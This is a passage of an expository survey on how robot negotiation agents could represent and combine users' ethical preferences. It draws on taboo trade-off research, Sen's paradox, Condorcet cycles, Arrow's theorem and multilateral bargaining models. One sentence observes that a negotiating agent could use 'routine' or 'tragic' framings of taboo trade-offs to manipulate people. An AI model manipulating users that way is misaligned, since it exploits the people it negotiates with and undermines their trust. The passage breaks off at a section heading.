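Suppose a user is asked who should take the lift first, a man who is late for his sister's funeral or a lost girl looking for her parents, and cannot say that either has the stronger claim. If the two claims were exactly equal, a slight addition to one should make it the stronger. But the user may still be unable to choose after learning that the girl is also tired. In that case the claims are incomparable for this user, meaning that neither is stronger and they are not equal.

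A utility function cannot express this, because two numbers are either equal or one is higher. If an agent records the two claims as a tie, the girl's tiredness, however low its grade, decides who goes first. An agent could instead hold several utility functions for the same user and treat one outcome as better only if all of them rank it higher. That would represent the user more faithfully, but the agent would often have no preference to act on.

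Some options that seem incomparable may only be hard to compare. *Protected Values, Range Effects, Guilt, and Tradeoff Difficulty in Moral Decision Making* describes earlier research in which people found it hard to compare, for example, a higher risk of cancer with a lower risk of osteoporosis, but often gave consistent answers anyway. The same work suggests that people with protected values are unwilling rather than unable to make a comparison.

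*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) adopts the philosopher Joseph Raz's explanation for why people are unwilling to put a price on some things, such as friendship. Shoppers compare apples with oranges without shame, but part of being somebody's friend is refusing to price the friendship, so a person who names a price is no longer a friend in the full sense. Raz calls this constitutive incommensurability. On this view, an agent that asks its user to score a friendship against a sum of money is asking the user to do something wrong.

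### When the offer itself offends

In ordinary bargaining, an unwelcome offer does no harm because the other side can reject it, but an offer that involves an ethical preference can offend even if it is rejected. Fiske and Tetlock point out in *Taboo Trade-offs* that people who are asked what their children or their loyalty to their country are worth find the question itself offensive.

Tetlock and colleagues gave 228 people a story about a hospital director who has to decide whether to save a five-year-old boy. In one version, the boy's liver transplant would cost $1 million that the hospital could spend on equipment and salaries. The researchers call this a taboo trade-off because it sets a life against money. In the other version, the director can save either this boy or another sick boy, which is a tragic trade-off between two lives. The researchers also varied which option the director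 chose and whether he decided quickly or after long thought.

On a scale from 1 to 7, outrage at the taboo trade-off between a child and money averaged 5.41 when Robert kept the money and 2.45 when he saved Johnny. Outrage was higher when he decided after long thought (4.48) than when he decided quickly (3.23). In the tragic version, where he chose between two children, outrage was lower after long thought (3.18) than after a quick decision (4.37).

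People differ on which trades are taboo. In another experiment, Tetlock and colleagues recruited students from political groups and asked them about buying and selling things like votes, body parts and adoption rights. These trades outraged conservatives, liberals and socialists, but libertarians hardly minded them. An agent therefore cannot rely on a standard list of offers to avoid.

Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, studied people in a real conflict. They surveyed 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students about hypothetical peace deals. They classed as moral absolutists those who would not give up a particular claim whatever the benefit to their people, including 46% of the settlers and 54% of the students. Each participant saw one of three versions of a deal, chosen at random.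 One group of settlers saw these:

- Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank, and there are two states.
- The deal is the same, but the United States also pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years.
- The deal is the same as the first, but the Palestinians also give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them.

Adding the money made non-absolutists less hostile to the deal, as a utility function would predict, but it made absolutists angrier and more inclined to support violent opposition. The same happened with the Palestinian groups, and in some versions the added benefit was a life free of violence instead of money. Atran (Library of Social Science, 2018) says research with Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians has also found that material incentives can backfire.

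A sacrifice by the other side had the opposite effect. Among absolutist students, it roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust at the deal. Among absolutist settlers, it cut the odds of strong support for violence to a quarter. The participants did not think the sacrifice made the deal more likely to succeed, so the gesture itself seems to have produced the benefit. An agent that models its opponent only through the material benefits of each offer would choose the wrong concession.

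Most disputes between robots, such as over a queue for a lift, will cause much milder reactions than disputes over the future of Jerusalem. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often go along with a taboo trade-off when somebody describes it as routine or tragic. A negotiating agent could use such descriptions to avoid offence, but also to manipulate people.

### Negotiations over values and over interests

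Few of these experiments involved actual negotiation. In *Do Negotiation Interventions Matter?*, Harinck and Druckman (2017) had 127 pairs of people negotiate over either resources or values. Pairs negotiating over values generally reached agreements with lower joint outcomes. Of three measures tested that might help, one reversed this pattern. It was other-affirmation, in which negotiators think positively about the other party. Harinck and Druckman's follow-up, *Values and interests*, combined this exercise with mediation. Joint outcomes were best when an implicit form of the exercise was used with a directive mediator.

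Harinck and De Dreu compared negotiations over interests and over values in *Negotiating interests or values and reaching integrative agreements* (2004). They found that negotiators reached an early impasse more often when they had plenty of time. Negotiators who reached one had made little effort at first to find a deal that was good for both sides, and changed their approach afterward.

Value conflicts tend to produce worse agreements, but people can still negotiate over them, and the result depends partly on how each side regards the other. It is unclear how much of this applies to software agents. They can reach an agreement without respecting each other, but the users it affects may still resent it.

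### Sen's liberal paradox

Sen (1970) proved that preferences about other people's lives can bring individual rights into conflict with Pareto optimality, even when every user has an ordinary utility function. Sen starts from the idea that some matters are a person's own business, such as whether to sleep on their back or belly, even if most of their neighbours are "nosey enough" to have a view.

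The best-known illustration, retold on Econlib, involves two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. Prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but would prefer that Prude have to.

| Outcome | Prude's ranking | Lewd's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Prude reads it | 2nd | 1st |
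| Lewd reads it | 3rd | 2nd |
| Nobody reads it | 1st | 3rd |

1. Whether Prude reads the book is Prude's business. Prude would rather not, so "nobody reads it" beats "Prude reads it".
2. Whether Lewd reads it is Lewd's business. Lewd would like to, so "Lewd reads it" beats "nobody reads it".
3. Both of them prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so by the Pareto standard the former is better.

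Each outcome loses to another, so there is no best choice. Sen proved that every method of ranking outcomes for a group has this problem for some set of preferences, if it respects unanimous preferences and gives at least two people the final say over one private matter each.

If both people exercise their rights, Lewd reads the book, although both would prefer Prude to read it. Their agents could negotiate a deal in which Prude reads the book and Lewd doesn't. One view is that this solves the problem, because people are free to give up their rights by agreement. But under the deal, Prude reads an unwanted book and Lewd gives up a wanted one, only because each has opinions about what the other reads. Someone would also have to check that Prude actually read it.

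Some philosophers answer Sen by using the Pareto standard to choose a general code of rights rather than to judge each decision people make under it. A designer could do something similar by keeping certain matters, such as whether a user discloses an illness, out of the negotiation. The agents will then sometimes miss an outcome that every user would have preferred. The designer also has to decide which matters are private, and people disagree about that on ethical grounds.

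### Whether to compromise on moral questions

An agent that can make concessions on its user's behalf will sometimes concede on moral matters, which raises the question of when a person should. One practical argument for conceding is that, as Baron and Leshner note, if a decision has to respect every absolute value, one person can dictate the result by claiming to have one, and two people with conflicting absolutes can make any decision impossible. People may also be wrong about ethics, and compromise is a way to live with others who are equally sincere.

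Margalit (2009), in *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises*, defends compromise for the sake of peace, even when the result is less just. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, Margalit holds that a peace can be justified without being just. Margalit's one limit is that people must never, whatever the consequences, make a rotten compromise, which is an agreement that establishes or maintains a regime of cruelty and humiliation. Margalit argues that such a regime does not treat people as human, and so attacks the shared humanity on which morality rests.

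Applying this limit requires judgment. A review in Commonweal points out that Margalit regards some inhuman regimes as worse than others, and considers a compromise with Stalin more acceptable than one with Hitler. This ranking is hard to reconcile with a ban that holds "come what may", because it appears to weigh one evil against another.

Objections to compromise go beyond Margalit's. Lim and Baron mention the view that some practices, such as academic standards, should be inviolable. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, whom Baron and Leshner quote, objects that cost-benefit analysis ignores the difference between higher and lower goods, and so treats an endangered species as one more item with a price. People who hold such views see even a small concession as giving up the principle.

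Even utilitarians, who think that any value can in principle be traded off, have a reason to follow some rules without exception, because real exceptions are rare and people are bad at recognising them. Baron and Leshner give the example of political terrorists, who believe that their acts serve the greater good and have almost always been wrong. It may therefore be better never to commit terrorism, even when it seems justified. The argument applies with some force to a robot that has a few facts about a stranger and less than a second to decide.

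### What a utility function can represent

A utility function suits considerations that a person will weigh against each other, such as injury and lateness. It can also include preferences about how strangers are treated, as long as the outcomes describe that treatment. Sen's example shows, however, that the agreement may then override somebody's rights. A utility function can also represent a fixed order of priority, though not with RobEthiChor's grades.

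An agent handles prohibitions better with a separate check, which has a stated limit on risk and removes forbidden outcomes before the agent scores the rest. RobEthiChor has such a check for hard ethics but none for the individual user's convictions. Adding one would be easy, but each personal prohibition works as a veto, and vetoes become a greater obstacle to agreement as the number of parties grows.

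Incomparable options fit a utility function less well, because the function has to impose a ranking or a tie that the person does not recognise. Preferences about the negotiation itself fit worst. A person may mind who made an offer, what it put a price on, or whether their own agent consented, even if the final outcome is the same. An agent could account for these preferences only if it scored the history of the negotiation as well as the result.

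## Why pairwise agreements may not combine

The simplest way to extend RobEthiChor to a larger group is to let every pair of robots negotiate as before and then combine the results. Three robots need three negotiations, but ten need 45, which would take about 30 seconds if run one after another at the average speed in the tests. The results often fit together. For example, if Ann's robot wins against both others, Ann takes the lift first, and the negotiation between the other two settles who goes second. But sometimes all three negotiations end in agreement and no robot has won against both others, so the results don't settle who should go first.

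### Three agreements and nobody first

Suppose Ann is injured, Ben is elderly and Cem is late for a flight, and none of them has any other active condition. They grade the three conditions like this:

| Condition | Ann's grade | Ben's grade | Cem's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injured (Ann) | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Elderly (Ben) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Late (Cem) | 5 | 1 | 3 |

A robot gives way if, by its own user's grades, the other user's condition scores higher than its user's own.

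- Between Ann and Ben, Ben's robot yields, because Ben grades injury at 5 and age at 3. Ann's robot would not yield to Ben's.
- Between Ben and Cem, Cem's robot yields, because Cem grades age at 5 and lateness at 3. Ben's robot would not yield to Cem's.
- Between Cem and Ann, Ann's robot yields, because Ann grades lateness at 5 and injury at 3. Cem's robot would not yield to Ann's.

The pairwise agreements put Ann before Ben, Ben before Cem, and Cem before Ann. The result is the same whichever robot opens the negotiation, because only one side of each pair is willing to yield. The default rule of Memon and colleagues does not help either, because it applies only when a negotiation fails.

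All three robots will probably wait. Ann's robot waits for Cem's, which waits for Ben's, which waits for Ann's. Each has won one negotiation and lost one, but a robot ranked second in a consistent order would have the same record. Ann's robot therefore cannot tell whether the order is consistent or circular unless the robots compare results.

Pairwise agreements would not often form a circle. If three users with one condition each ranked the conditions at random, and a coin toss decided which robot opened each negotiation, a circle would form in 2 cases out of 27, or about 7%. Real users' rankings probably agree more than random ones, for instance about emergencies, which would make circles rarer.

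The default rule can also complete a circle. Suppose Ann instead grades injury at 5 and lateness at 3. Neither her robot nor Cem's will yield to the other, so the default rule lets whichever arrived first go first. If that was Cem's, the three results still form a circle.

### Condorcet cycles

The Marquis de Condorcet described this pattern in 1785, in a work on voting. With the original grades, the three users rank each other's claims as follows:

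| User | Strongest claim | Second | Weakest claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Cem | Ann | Ben |
| Ben | Ann | Ben | Cem |
| Cem | Ben | Cem | Ann |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) introduces the problem with these same three rankings. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle, in which one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and another prefers C to A.

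A pairwise negotiation ignores the third user, who also has a view about which of the other two should go first. Counting that view turns each negotiation into a vote among three people:

| Pair | Votes for the winner | Vote for the loser |
|---|---|---|
| Ann and Ben | Ann (from Ann and Ben) | Ben (from Cem) |
| Ben and Cem | Ben (from Ben and Cem) | Cem (from Ann) |
| Cem and Ann | Cem (from Cem and Ann) | Ann (from Ben) |

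The cycle remains. In each pair, the two people involved already agree, so the third can only lose by two votes to one.

A third person's vote does help when the two people in a pair disagree. In the variant where Ann puts injury first, Ann and Cem each favour their own claim, and Ben sides with Ann. Ann's claim then beats both of the others, which breaks the circle that the default rule had completed.

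### A knockout lets the schedule pick the winner

One way to get a result from a cycle is to hold a knockout, in which two robots negotiate and the winner negotiates with the third.

| First negotiation | Winner | Second negotiation | Goes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Ben | Ann | Ann and Cem | Cem |
| Ben and Cem | Ben | Ben and Ann | Ann |
| Cem and Ann | Cem | Cem and Ben | Ben |

The robot that sits out the first negotiation wins, so whoever sets the schedule picks the winner. The schedule determines the winner even if nobody sets it on purpose. For example, if the robots negotiate in order of arrival, the last to arrive sits out the first negotiation and so goes first, whereas under the default rule the first to arrive would go first.

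Larger knockouts can be just as open to manipulation. In *Knockout Tournaments Admitting All Candidates as Winners*, De Baets and De Santis (2024) studied contests in which voters decide each match by majority. They constructed rankings for nine voters and eight candidates under which a suitable bracket lets any of the eight win. This is impossible with four candidates, because each would have to be able to beat two others. That requires eight wins, but four candidates form only six pairs. Keeping two favourites apart until the final, as sports tournaments do, does not solve the problem once there are 16 candidates.

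A favourable schedule is also easy to find. *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* (2015) examines two common ways for a parliament to choose among several proposals. The amendment procedure works like the knockout above, with each winner facing the next proposal on the list. The successive procedure takes one proposal at a time and stops at the first that a majority accepts. Given the voters' rankings, a computer can quickly find an order under either procedure that makes a chosen proposal win, if there is one. Under the successive procedure, even a proposal that would beat every other in a direct vote is sure to win only if it comes last or second to last.

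With four users, a knockout can also produce a result that everybody thinks is wrong. Suppose Dora joins the queue with a small child. Ann grades this condition at 4, Cem grades it at 2, and Ben has no disposition about it. Dora grades lateness at 5, small children at 3, and injury and age at 1. The robots negotiate in this order:

1. Cem's robot yields to Ben's.
2. Ben's robot yields to Ann's.
3. Ann's robot yields to Dora's, because Ann grades a small child at 4 and injury at 3. Dora's robot would not yield to Ann's.

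Dora goes first. Yet all four users, including Dora, rank lateness above having a small child, so they all think Cem should go before Dora.

### Fixed orders, lotteries and scores

Another repair is to use a fixed order, such as order of arrival, whenever the votes form a cycle. This is quick and predictable, but it can make the order of two people depend on what somebody thinks of a third. Suppose Cem arrived first, then Ben, then Ann. The votes form a cycle, so Ben goes before Ann. If Ann now lowers the grade for lateness from 5 to 2, Ann beats both of the others and the cycle disappears. Ann then goes before Ben, even though nobody has changed their mind about Ann and Ben.

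A lottery avoids favouring anyone in advance. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) studies a rule called maximal lotteries, which sets the probabilities so that no other option or lottery would beat the chosen lottery in a majority vote, on average. If one user's option beats all the others, it wins with certainty. In the case of Ann, Ben and Cem, each has a one in three chance.

When the majorities in a cycle of three differ in size, each option's chance is proportional to the majority between the other two. If Ann beats Ben by 5 votes, Ben beats Cem by 3 and Cem beats Ann by 1, then Cem has a chance of 5/9, Ann 3/9 and Ben 1/9. Cem does well because only Ben beats Cem, and Ben loses heavily to Ann.

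The case for using chance is partly mathematical. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) proves that no rule without randomness can meet both of two conditions. Roughly, two groups that would make the same choice separately should also make it together, and adding near-copies of one option should not change the other options' chances of being chosen. Maximal lotteries, which use randomness, meet both conditions.

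People may still dislike having a machine draw lots over an ethical question. In this example, the winner would be uncomfortable too, because each of the three thinks someone else has the strongest claim.

A robot could instead add up everyone's grades, but here the total is 9 for each condition. Giving points for first, second and third place also produces a three-way tie. These ties occur because the three users are in exactly matching positions, so no rule that treats them alike can choose one of them without using chance or some outside fact, such as who arrived first.

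Scores do produce a winner in less symmetrical cases. If Ann grades injury at 4 instead of 3, Ann wins with a total of 10. But this gives more influence to users who assign bigger numbers, which RobEthiChor avoids.

### Arrow's theorem

Each of these repairs has a drawback, and the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that some drawback is unavoidable. Arrow considered methods that take a finite group's individual rankings, with ties allowed, and produce a collective comparison of the options. The theorem is that if there are more than two options, no such method meets all five of these conditions:

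1. Unrestricted domain: the method works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
2. Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
3. Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
4. Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences the group always shares, whatever the others prefer.
5. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the group ranks two options depends only on how each person ranks those two.

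The theorem applies only when there are at least three options. Two users at a lift have only two, so it does not apply to them, but a third user adds a third option. Two robots choosing among three lifts would also face the problem, because the theorem depends on the number of options rather than the number of people.

Pairwise majority voting meets every condition except social ordering. The repairs give up different ones:

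| Method | Result for Ann, Ben and Cem | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Always use order of arrival | Whoever arrived first | Weak Pareto, because it ignores preferences |
| Use order of arrival only in a cycle | Whoever arrived first | Independence |
| Always follow one user's ranking | That user's favourite | Non-dictatorship |
| Knockout | Whoever sits out the first round | Social ordering, and weak Pareto with four or more options |
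| Maximal lottery | One in three each | Social ordering, because it gives probabilities instead of a ranking |
| Points for places in each ranking | Three-way tie | Independence |
| Adding up grades | Three-way tie | The restriction to rankings |

Slightly relaxing the demand for a ranking does not help much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version where the group's strict preferences must be consistent but its ties need not be. Allan Gibbard showed that, if the other conditions stay in place, the only methods left give a veto to every member of some subset of the group. If that subset includes everyone, this amounts to bargaining under a unanimity rule, where a cycle of preferences can end in no agreement.

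The theorem does not apply to adding up grades, because grades contain more information than rankings. Grading two options "good" and "terrible" puts them in the same order as grading them "good" and "acceptable", but "terrible" is a worse grade than "acceptable". Ranking options by their median grade also meets all five conditions, restated for grades, if the number of people is odd and at least three.

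Combining grades is difficult because users have to mean similar things by them. If one person's "good" may be another's "acceptable", an impossibility result closely related to Arrow's still applies. Amartya Sen showed that even precise numbers do not remove the impossibility unless they are comparable between people. Nothing guarantees that RobEthiChor's grades are comparable in this way.

### Preferences that do not form cycles

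The remaining way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result is to drop unrestricted domain, the condition that a method must handle every possible combination of rankings, even though some combinations may never occur in practice.

The best-known restriction is that preferences are single-peaked. This means that everyone judges the options along one common scale, and each person has a favourite point on it and likes the other options less the further they are from that point in either direction. Suppose three users are deciding whether a hospital lift should wait 0, 1 or 5 minutes for a patient who is on the way. The first prefers 5 minutes, then 1, then 0. The second prefers 0, then 1, then 5. The third prefers 1, then 5, then 0. These preferences are single-peaked, and one minute beats each alternative by two votes to one.

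Duncan Black proved in 1948 that if the number of voters is odd and their preferences are single-peaked along the same scale, majority voting always produces a ranking. The winner is the favourite of the median voter when voters are ordered by where their favourites fall on the scale. With an even number of voters, ties can prevent a consistent ranking. If one of two users ranks the options C, A, B and the other ranks them B, C, A, then A ties with B and B ties with C, but both users prefer C to A. Adding a fixed artificial vote that is single-peaked on the same scale restores a consistent ranking.

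The rankings of Ann, Ben and Cem are not single-peaked on any scale, as Morreau (2014), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, points out for Condorcet's example. With three options, preferences are single-peaked on a scale exactly when nobody ranks the middle option last. Here, no option can go in the middle, because Ann ranks Ben last, Ben ranks Cem last and Cem ranks Ann last.

A hospital could apply this test by not letting anyone grade an emergency as the least important of three claims. Majority votes among an odd number of users then could not form a cycle over those claims, but pairwise negotiations still could. Suppose Ann ranks the claims Cem, Ann, Ben, while Ben ranks them Ann, Cem, Ben and Cem ranks them Ben, Cem, Ann. Nobody ranks Cem last, and Cem would win a majority vote against either of the others. But Ben and Cem would each yield to the other, so if Ben's robot opens the negotiation,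 Ben wins it and the three agreements form a cycle.

It is unclear how often ethical preferences are single-peaked. A question of degree, such as how long a lift should wait, has a natural scale, but there is no natural scale for comparing injury, age and lateness with one another. Political choices raise the same difficulty. Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that majority voting usually has no stable winner when options vary in two or more dimensions.

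Discussion may make people's preferences easier to combine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that deliberation sometimes brings them closer to being single-peaked. Negotiation between RobEthiChor's robots doesn't have this effect, because nothing they exchange changes a user's profile.

### One robot with several users

In June 2026, Reichert and colleagues moved the negotiation inside a single robot, which is already helping one user when another interrupts with a request. In what they call self-negotiation, the robot holds both users' profiles and works through the usual offers, switching between the two points of view. The interrupting user's side always makes the first offer, and the default rule is unchanged.

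In one example, a robot is guiding a user who has a small child and urgently needs a bathroom when an elderly user asks for the way to the pharmacy. Both profiles favour the user with the child, so the robot continues guiding that user.

The researchers tested the framework in simulation with ten invented users, running each of the 45 pairs twice so that the users swapped roles. In all 90 runs, the outcome matched the answer they had worked out by hand, and it never depended on who interrupted whom.

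The whole process took between about 1.0 and 1.6 seconds, even with 100 dispositions and every condition active. About 1 second of this was spent loading the newcomer's data. Two RobEthiChor robots needed 11.5 seconds on average with profiles of that size.

Reichert and colleagues write in their abstract that the system "supports multilateral negotiation among users", but every test involved two users. They explain that the robot could handle more than two by running several two-user negotiations and combining the results under some policy, which they leave for future work.

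Without such a policy, a cycle could keep the robot from ever finishing a task. Suppose it is guiding Ann when Cem interrupts. Ann yields, so the robot turns to Cem. Ben then interrupts, and Cem yields. If Ann is still waiting and asks again, Ben yields, and the robot returns to guiding her. A single robot could detect this cycle more easily than three separate ones, because it has all the profiles and results.

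Reichert and colleagues raise a different problem that can occur without a cycle. Several newcomers may agree that one of them should have the robot, while the current user disagrees. Suppose Ben and Cem both think Cem has the strongest claim, but Ann, the current user, thinks hers is strongest. In pairwise negotiations, Ben yields to Cem, but Ann and Cem fail to agree, so Ann keeps the robot because she was there first. In a vote, Cem wins by two to one.

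The pairwise method in effect gives Ann a veto, which has some merit. Being left halfway to a gate is worse than waiting longer for help to begin, and without a veto, a group of friends could outvote any lone user. But the veto would let Ann keep the robot even if ten strangers thought Cem needed it more. Ben's opinion also deserves some weight, since Ben has given up a claim and is not part of Ann and Cem's dispute.

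A reasonable compromise would be to consult the other users only when the current user and a newcomer cannot agree, and to require more than a bare majority for an interruption. Reichert and colleagues suggest a similar protection for two users, in which the newcomer starts at a small disadvantage if the current user is less willing to be interrupted, for instance because the task is nearly finished. They also propose letting a robot call another to help whoever loses. That would make losing matter less, but the robots would need a policy for choosing which one goes.

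## What happens when an agreement needs three or more consents

A designer can put all the agents into one negotiation and look for a single agreement, instead of combining pairwise results. The designer must then decide how many agents have to consent. A unanimity rule requires every agent to accept, while majority rule requires only more than half. This choice affects how often the agents reach agreement and who benefits.

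### Fewer outcomes suit everyone

Suppose there are 1,000 possible outcomes, and each party finds any given outcome acceptable with probability 0.5, independently of the others. On average, 250 outcomes suit both parties in a two-party negotiation, about 31 suit all five parties in a five-party one, and about one suits all ten in a ten-party one. With ten parties, there is a 38% chance that no outcome suits everyone.

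People's views are seldom independent, though. Suppose half of the outcomes are ones that most people find reasonable, so that each party accepts them with a probability of 0.9, and each party accepts the rest with a probability of 0.1. Each party still accepts half of all outcomes on average, but the parties now have much more in common:

| Number of parties | Outcomes that suit all, independent views | Outcomes that suit all, similar views |
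|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 410 |
| 3 | 125 | 365 |
| 5 | 31 | 295 |
| 10 | 1 | 174 |

Opposed views reduce the chance of agreement more than similar views increase it. If one party accepts only the outcomes that another rejects, no agreement is possible, however well everyone else agrees.

Ethical disputes may also start with few possible outcomes. Three users can take turns in a lift in only six orders. If each user independently accepts any given order with a probability of 0.5, there is a 45% chance that no order suits all three. Personal prohibitions also add up: if each of 20 users rules out a random 10% of 1,000 outcomes, only about 122 remain.

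When several acceptable outcomes remain, the parties still have to choose one, and a third party makes that choice much harder to predict.

### Two bargainers have one equilibrium

In Rubinstein's model of two people dividing a dollar, the first proposer gets 53 cents if each round of delay reduces the dollar's value by 10%. More generally, the first proposer gets 1/(1 + δ) and the other person gets δ/(1 + δ), where the discount factor δ is the value today of a dollar received next round (0.9 in this example).

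Rubinstein proved that this is the only division in a subgame perfect equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, nobody could gain by acting differently at any point in the game, including points the players never reach. This rules out empty threats. Suppose Ann says she will reject anything below 90 cents, and Ben offers her 85. Even if Ann is sure of getting 90 cents next round, that is worth only 81 cents today, so she should accept. *Binding Agreements I* (Ray, 2006) shows that if such threats were allowed, any division could be an equilibrium even with two people.

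To prove that only one division remains, let M be the most that a proposer can get in any subgame perfect equilibrium, and m the least.

1. A responder who refuses becomes the next proposer and gets at least m, so they will not accept less than δm today. The proposer therefore gets at most 1 − δm, which means M ≤ 1 − δm.
2. A responder can't get more than M next round, so they will accept anything above δM today. The proposer can therefore get at least 1 − δM, which means m ≥ 1 − δM.
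3. Together, these give M ≤ 1 − δ(1 − δM), which simplifies to M ≤ 1/(1 + δ). The same steps give m ≥ 1/(1 + δ). Since m cannot exceed M, both equal 1/(1 + δ).

### Three bargainers can have any division

Avner Shaked showed that this result fails when three people take turns to propose a division and all of them must accept it. If δ is at least 0.5, every division of the dollar is the result of some subgame perfect equilibrium. *Bargaining and markets* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 1990) restates the theorem, and *One–Memory in Multiperson Bargaining* (Okbay, 2012) sets out the equilibrium strategies.

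Suppose δ is 0.9, and Ann, Ben and Cem all expect Cem to get 90 cents and the other two 5 cents each. Ann makes the first proposal, so it seems that she could suggest something more even. The following strategies make that a mistake:

1. Ann proposes 40 cents for herself and 30 each for Ben and Cem. She has asked for more than the 5 cents that everyone expected.
2. Whenever a proposer asks for too much, everyone starts to expect that one of the responders will get the whole dollar next round. It is the first responder in the fixed order whom the proposer offered less than 50 cents. There is always one, because a proposer who keeps something cannot give both of the others 50 cents.
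3. Here, that person is Ben. He rejects the 30 cents, because a dollar next round is worth 90 cents today.
4. Ben proposes to keep the whole dollar. Ann and Cem accept, because they expect the next proposer to suggest the same division if they refuse.
5. The next proposer would gain nothing by asking for a share, since that would only cause everyone to promise the dollar to somebody else.

Ann gets nothing, so she does better by proposing 5 cents for herself at the start. The same threats can support any division, including an even split. Ray points out that they can also support wasteful results.

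The threats would not work against a proposer who faces only one responder. The proposer could offer slightly more than δ, which the responder would prefer to a whole dollar next round, and keep the rest. With two responders, the proposer would have to offer both of them that much, which would cost more than a dollar if δ is above 0.5. Larger groups need less patience. In Ray's version, where the first person to reject a proposal makes the next one, the threats work for n people if δ is above 1/(n − 1), which is about 0.11 for ten people.

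Carvalho (2013), in *Perfect Equilibria in Replies in Multiplayer Bargaining*, describes Hans Haller's later extension to every discount factor. In Haller's version, responders reject any unexpected proposal, even one that would make them better off. Each expects another responder to reject it too, so their own vote makes no difference. Carvalho considers this a weakness, since voting for a good offer could do no harm and might help. He therefore required the strategies to remain sensible when responders sometimes vote by mistake. The existing strategies failed this test, but he constructed more complicated ones that passed, and every division was still possible.

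Theory therefore cannot predict what three patient agents will agree on when all must consent, unless it also specifies what they expect of one another. Agents that respond to each other's past behaviour, such as those that learn by bargaining with each other, could settle on a lopsided convention and punish a newcomer for proposing something fairer. RobEthiChor's robots could not, because their replies depend only on their own users' profiles and the conditions the robots know about.

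### Ways to restore a single result

One remedy is to assume stationary strategies, in which a player always acts the same way in the same situation, whatever happened earlier. Ann, Ben and Cem could then no longer punish anyone for a past proposal.

*Multilateral non-cooperative bargaining in a general utility space* (Kultti and Vartiainen, 2009) gives a condition that determines the shares. Let p be the share that a proposer keeps, and δ the fraction of its value that a share retains after a one-round delay. If Ann proposes first, Ben could refuse and propose next round, so he accepts δp today. Cem would have to wait two rounds to propose, so he accepts δ²p. The shares are therefore in the proportions 1, δ and δ². If δ is 0.9, Ann gets 37 cents of a dollar, Ben gets 33 and Cem gets 30.

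The shares also depend on who proposes after a rejection. Ray works out two other cases:

| Next proposer after a rejection | First proposer's share | Other two shares |
|---|---|---|
| The next person in a fixed order | 37 cents | 33 and 30 cents |
| The first person to reject | 36 cents | 32 cents each |
| A random member of the group | 40 cents | 30 cents each |

The differences disappear as δ approaches 1, and everyone gets a third.

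However, the order of turns can matter even when delay barely reduces the value of a deal, and an agent with no stake in a dispute can affect the result just by having a place in that order. Kultti and Vartiainen give an example in which two people divide a dollar, while a third has a separate prize that does not reduce what the others can get. The third person still takes a turn to propose and must consent. As δ approaches 1, the first person's share approaches one third and the second's approaches two thirds. The Nash solution, which maximises the product of their gains, would be an even split. The second person gets more because they can reject the first's offer and propose immediately, whereas the first, after rejecting the second's offer, has to wait for the third person's turn.

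Stationary strategies are also hard to justify by their simplicity alone. Okbay cites Osborne and Rubinstein's objection that players would have to keep expecting the same behaviour from somebody who had repeatedly done something else. Limiting the size of the agents' programs doesn't help either, since a program needs only four internal states to carry out Shaked's threats. But Okbay proves that if players have limited memory and can base their actions only on the current and previous rounds, the stationary result is again the only subgame perfect equilibrium.

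Another remedy is to let satisfied players leave. *Multilateral Bargaining* (Krishna and Serrano, 1996) uses this rule to extend Rubinstein's game to any number of players. A responder who accepts takes the offered share and leaves, while the others continue to bargain over what is left.

Suppose Ann again offers Ben and Cem 30 cents each. If Cem accepts and leaves, Ann and Ben divide the remaining 70 cents in Rubinstein's two-person game. If Ben rejects and makes the next proposal, he gets about 37 cents, worth 33 cents today. Ben may therefore hold out for slightly more than 30 cents, but nobody can credibly promise him the whole dollar. An offer y that leaves a responder indifferent between accepting and rejecting satisfies y = δ(1 − y)/(1 + δ), so y = δ/(1 + 2δ), or 32 cents, and Ann keeps 36.

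*Multi-Agent Bilateral Bargaining and the Nash Bargaining Solution* (Suh and Wen, 2003) also obtains a single equilibrium, from a series of two-person negotiations in which one person leaves after each agreement. But letting people leave may conflict with privacy. *Multilateral Negotiations with Private Side-Deals* (Baliga and Serrano, 2001) found that there are again several equilibria if responders see only their own shares.

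The remedy also requires an agreement that people can accept in parts. A passenger could accept third place in the queue for a lift and leave the other two to settle who goes first. Three flatmates who need to agree on one time for a plumber's visit cannot do this, because none of them gets anything until they all agree.

### Majority rule can leave someone with nothing

*Bargaining in Legislatures* (Baron and Ferejohn, 1989) developed the standard model of bargaining under majority rule. In its basic version, a randomly chosen member proposes a division, and the group votes on it. If the proposal fails, the process repeats with another randomly chosen proposer.

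If all three members follow stationary strategies and the vote fails, each will get a third of the dollar on average. With δ at 0.9, that is worth 30 cents today. Ann needs only one other vote, so she offers Ben 30 cents, keeps 70, and gives Cem nothing. Under unanimity, she would have to pay Cem 30 cents as well and would keep only 40. Under majority rule, all three have the same prospects until the proposer is chosen, but one of them always ends up with nothing.

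People who care about the public good can do badly too. *Bargaining in Legislatures over Particularistic and Collective Goods* (Volden and Wiseman, 2007) models a legislature that divides a budget between shared projects and benefits for particular members. A proposer whose partners care strongly about the shared projects can sometimes exploit this to spend less on those projects and keep more. Similarly, if a user cares strongly that patients in pain should not have to wait, their agent might vote for a proposal that helps patients only slightly and gives most of the other benefits to the proposer.

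### Coalitions and the core

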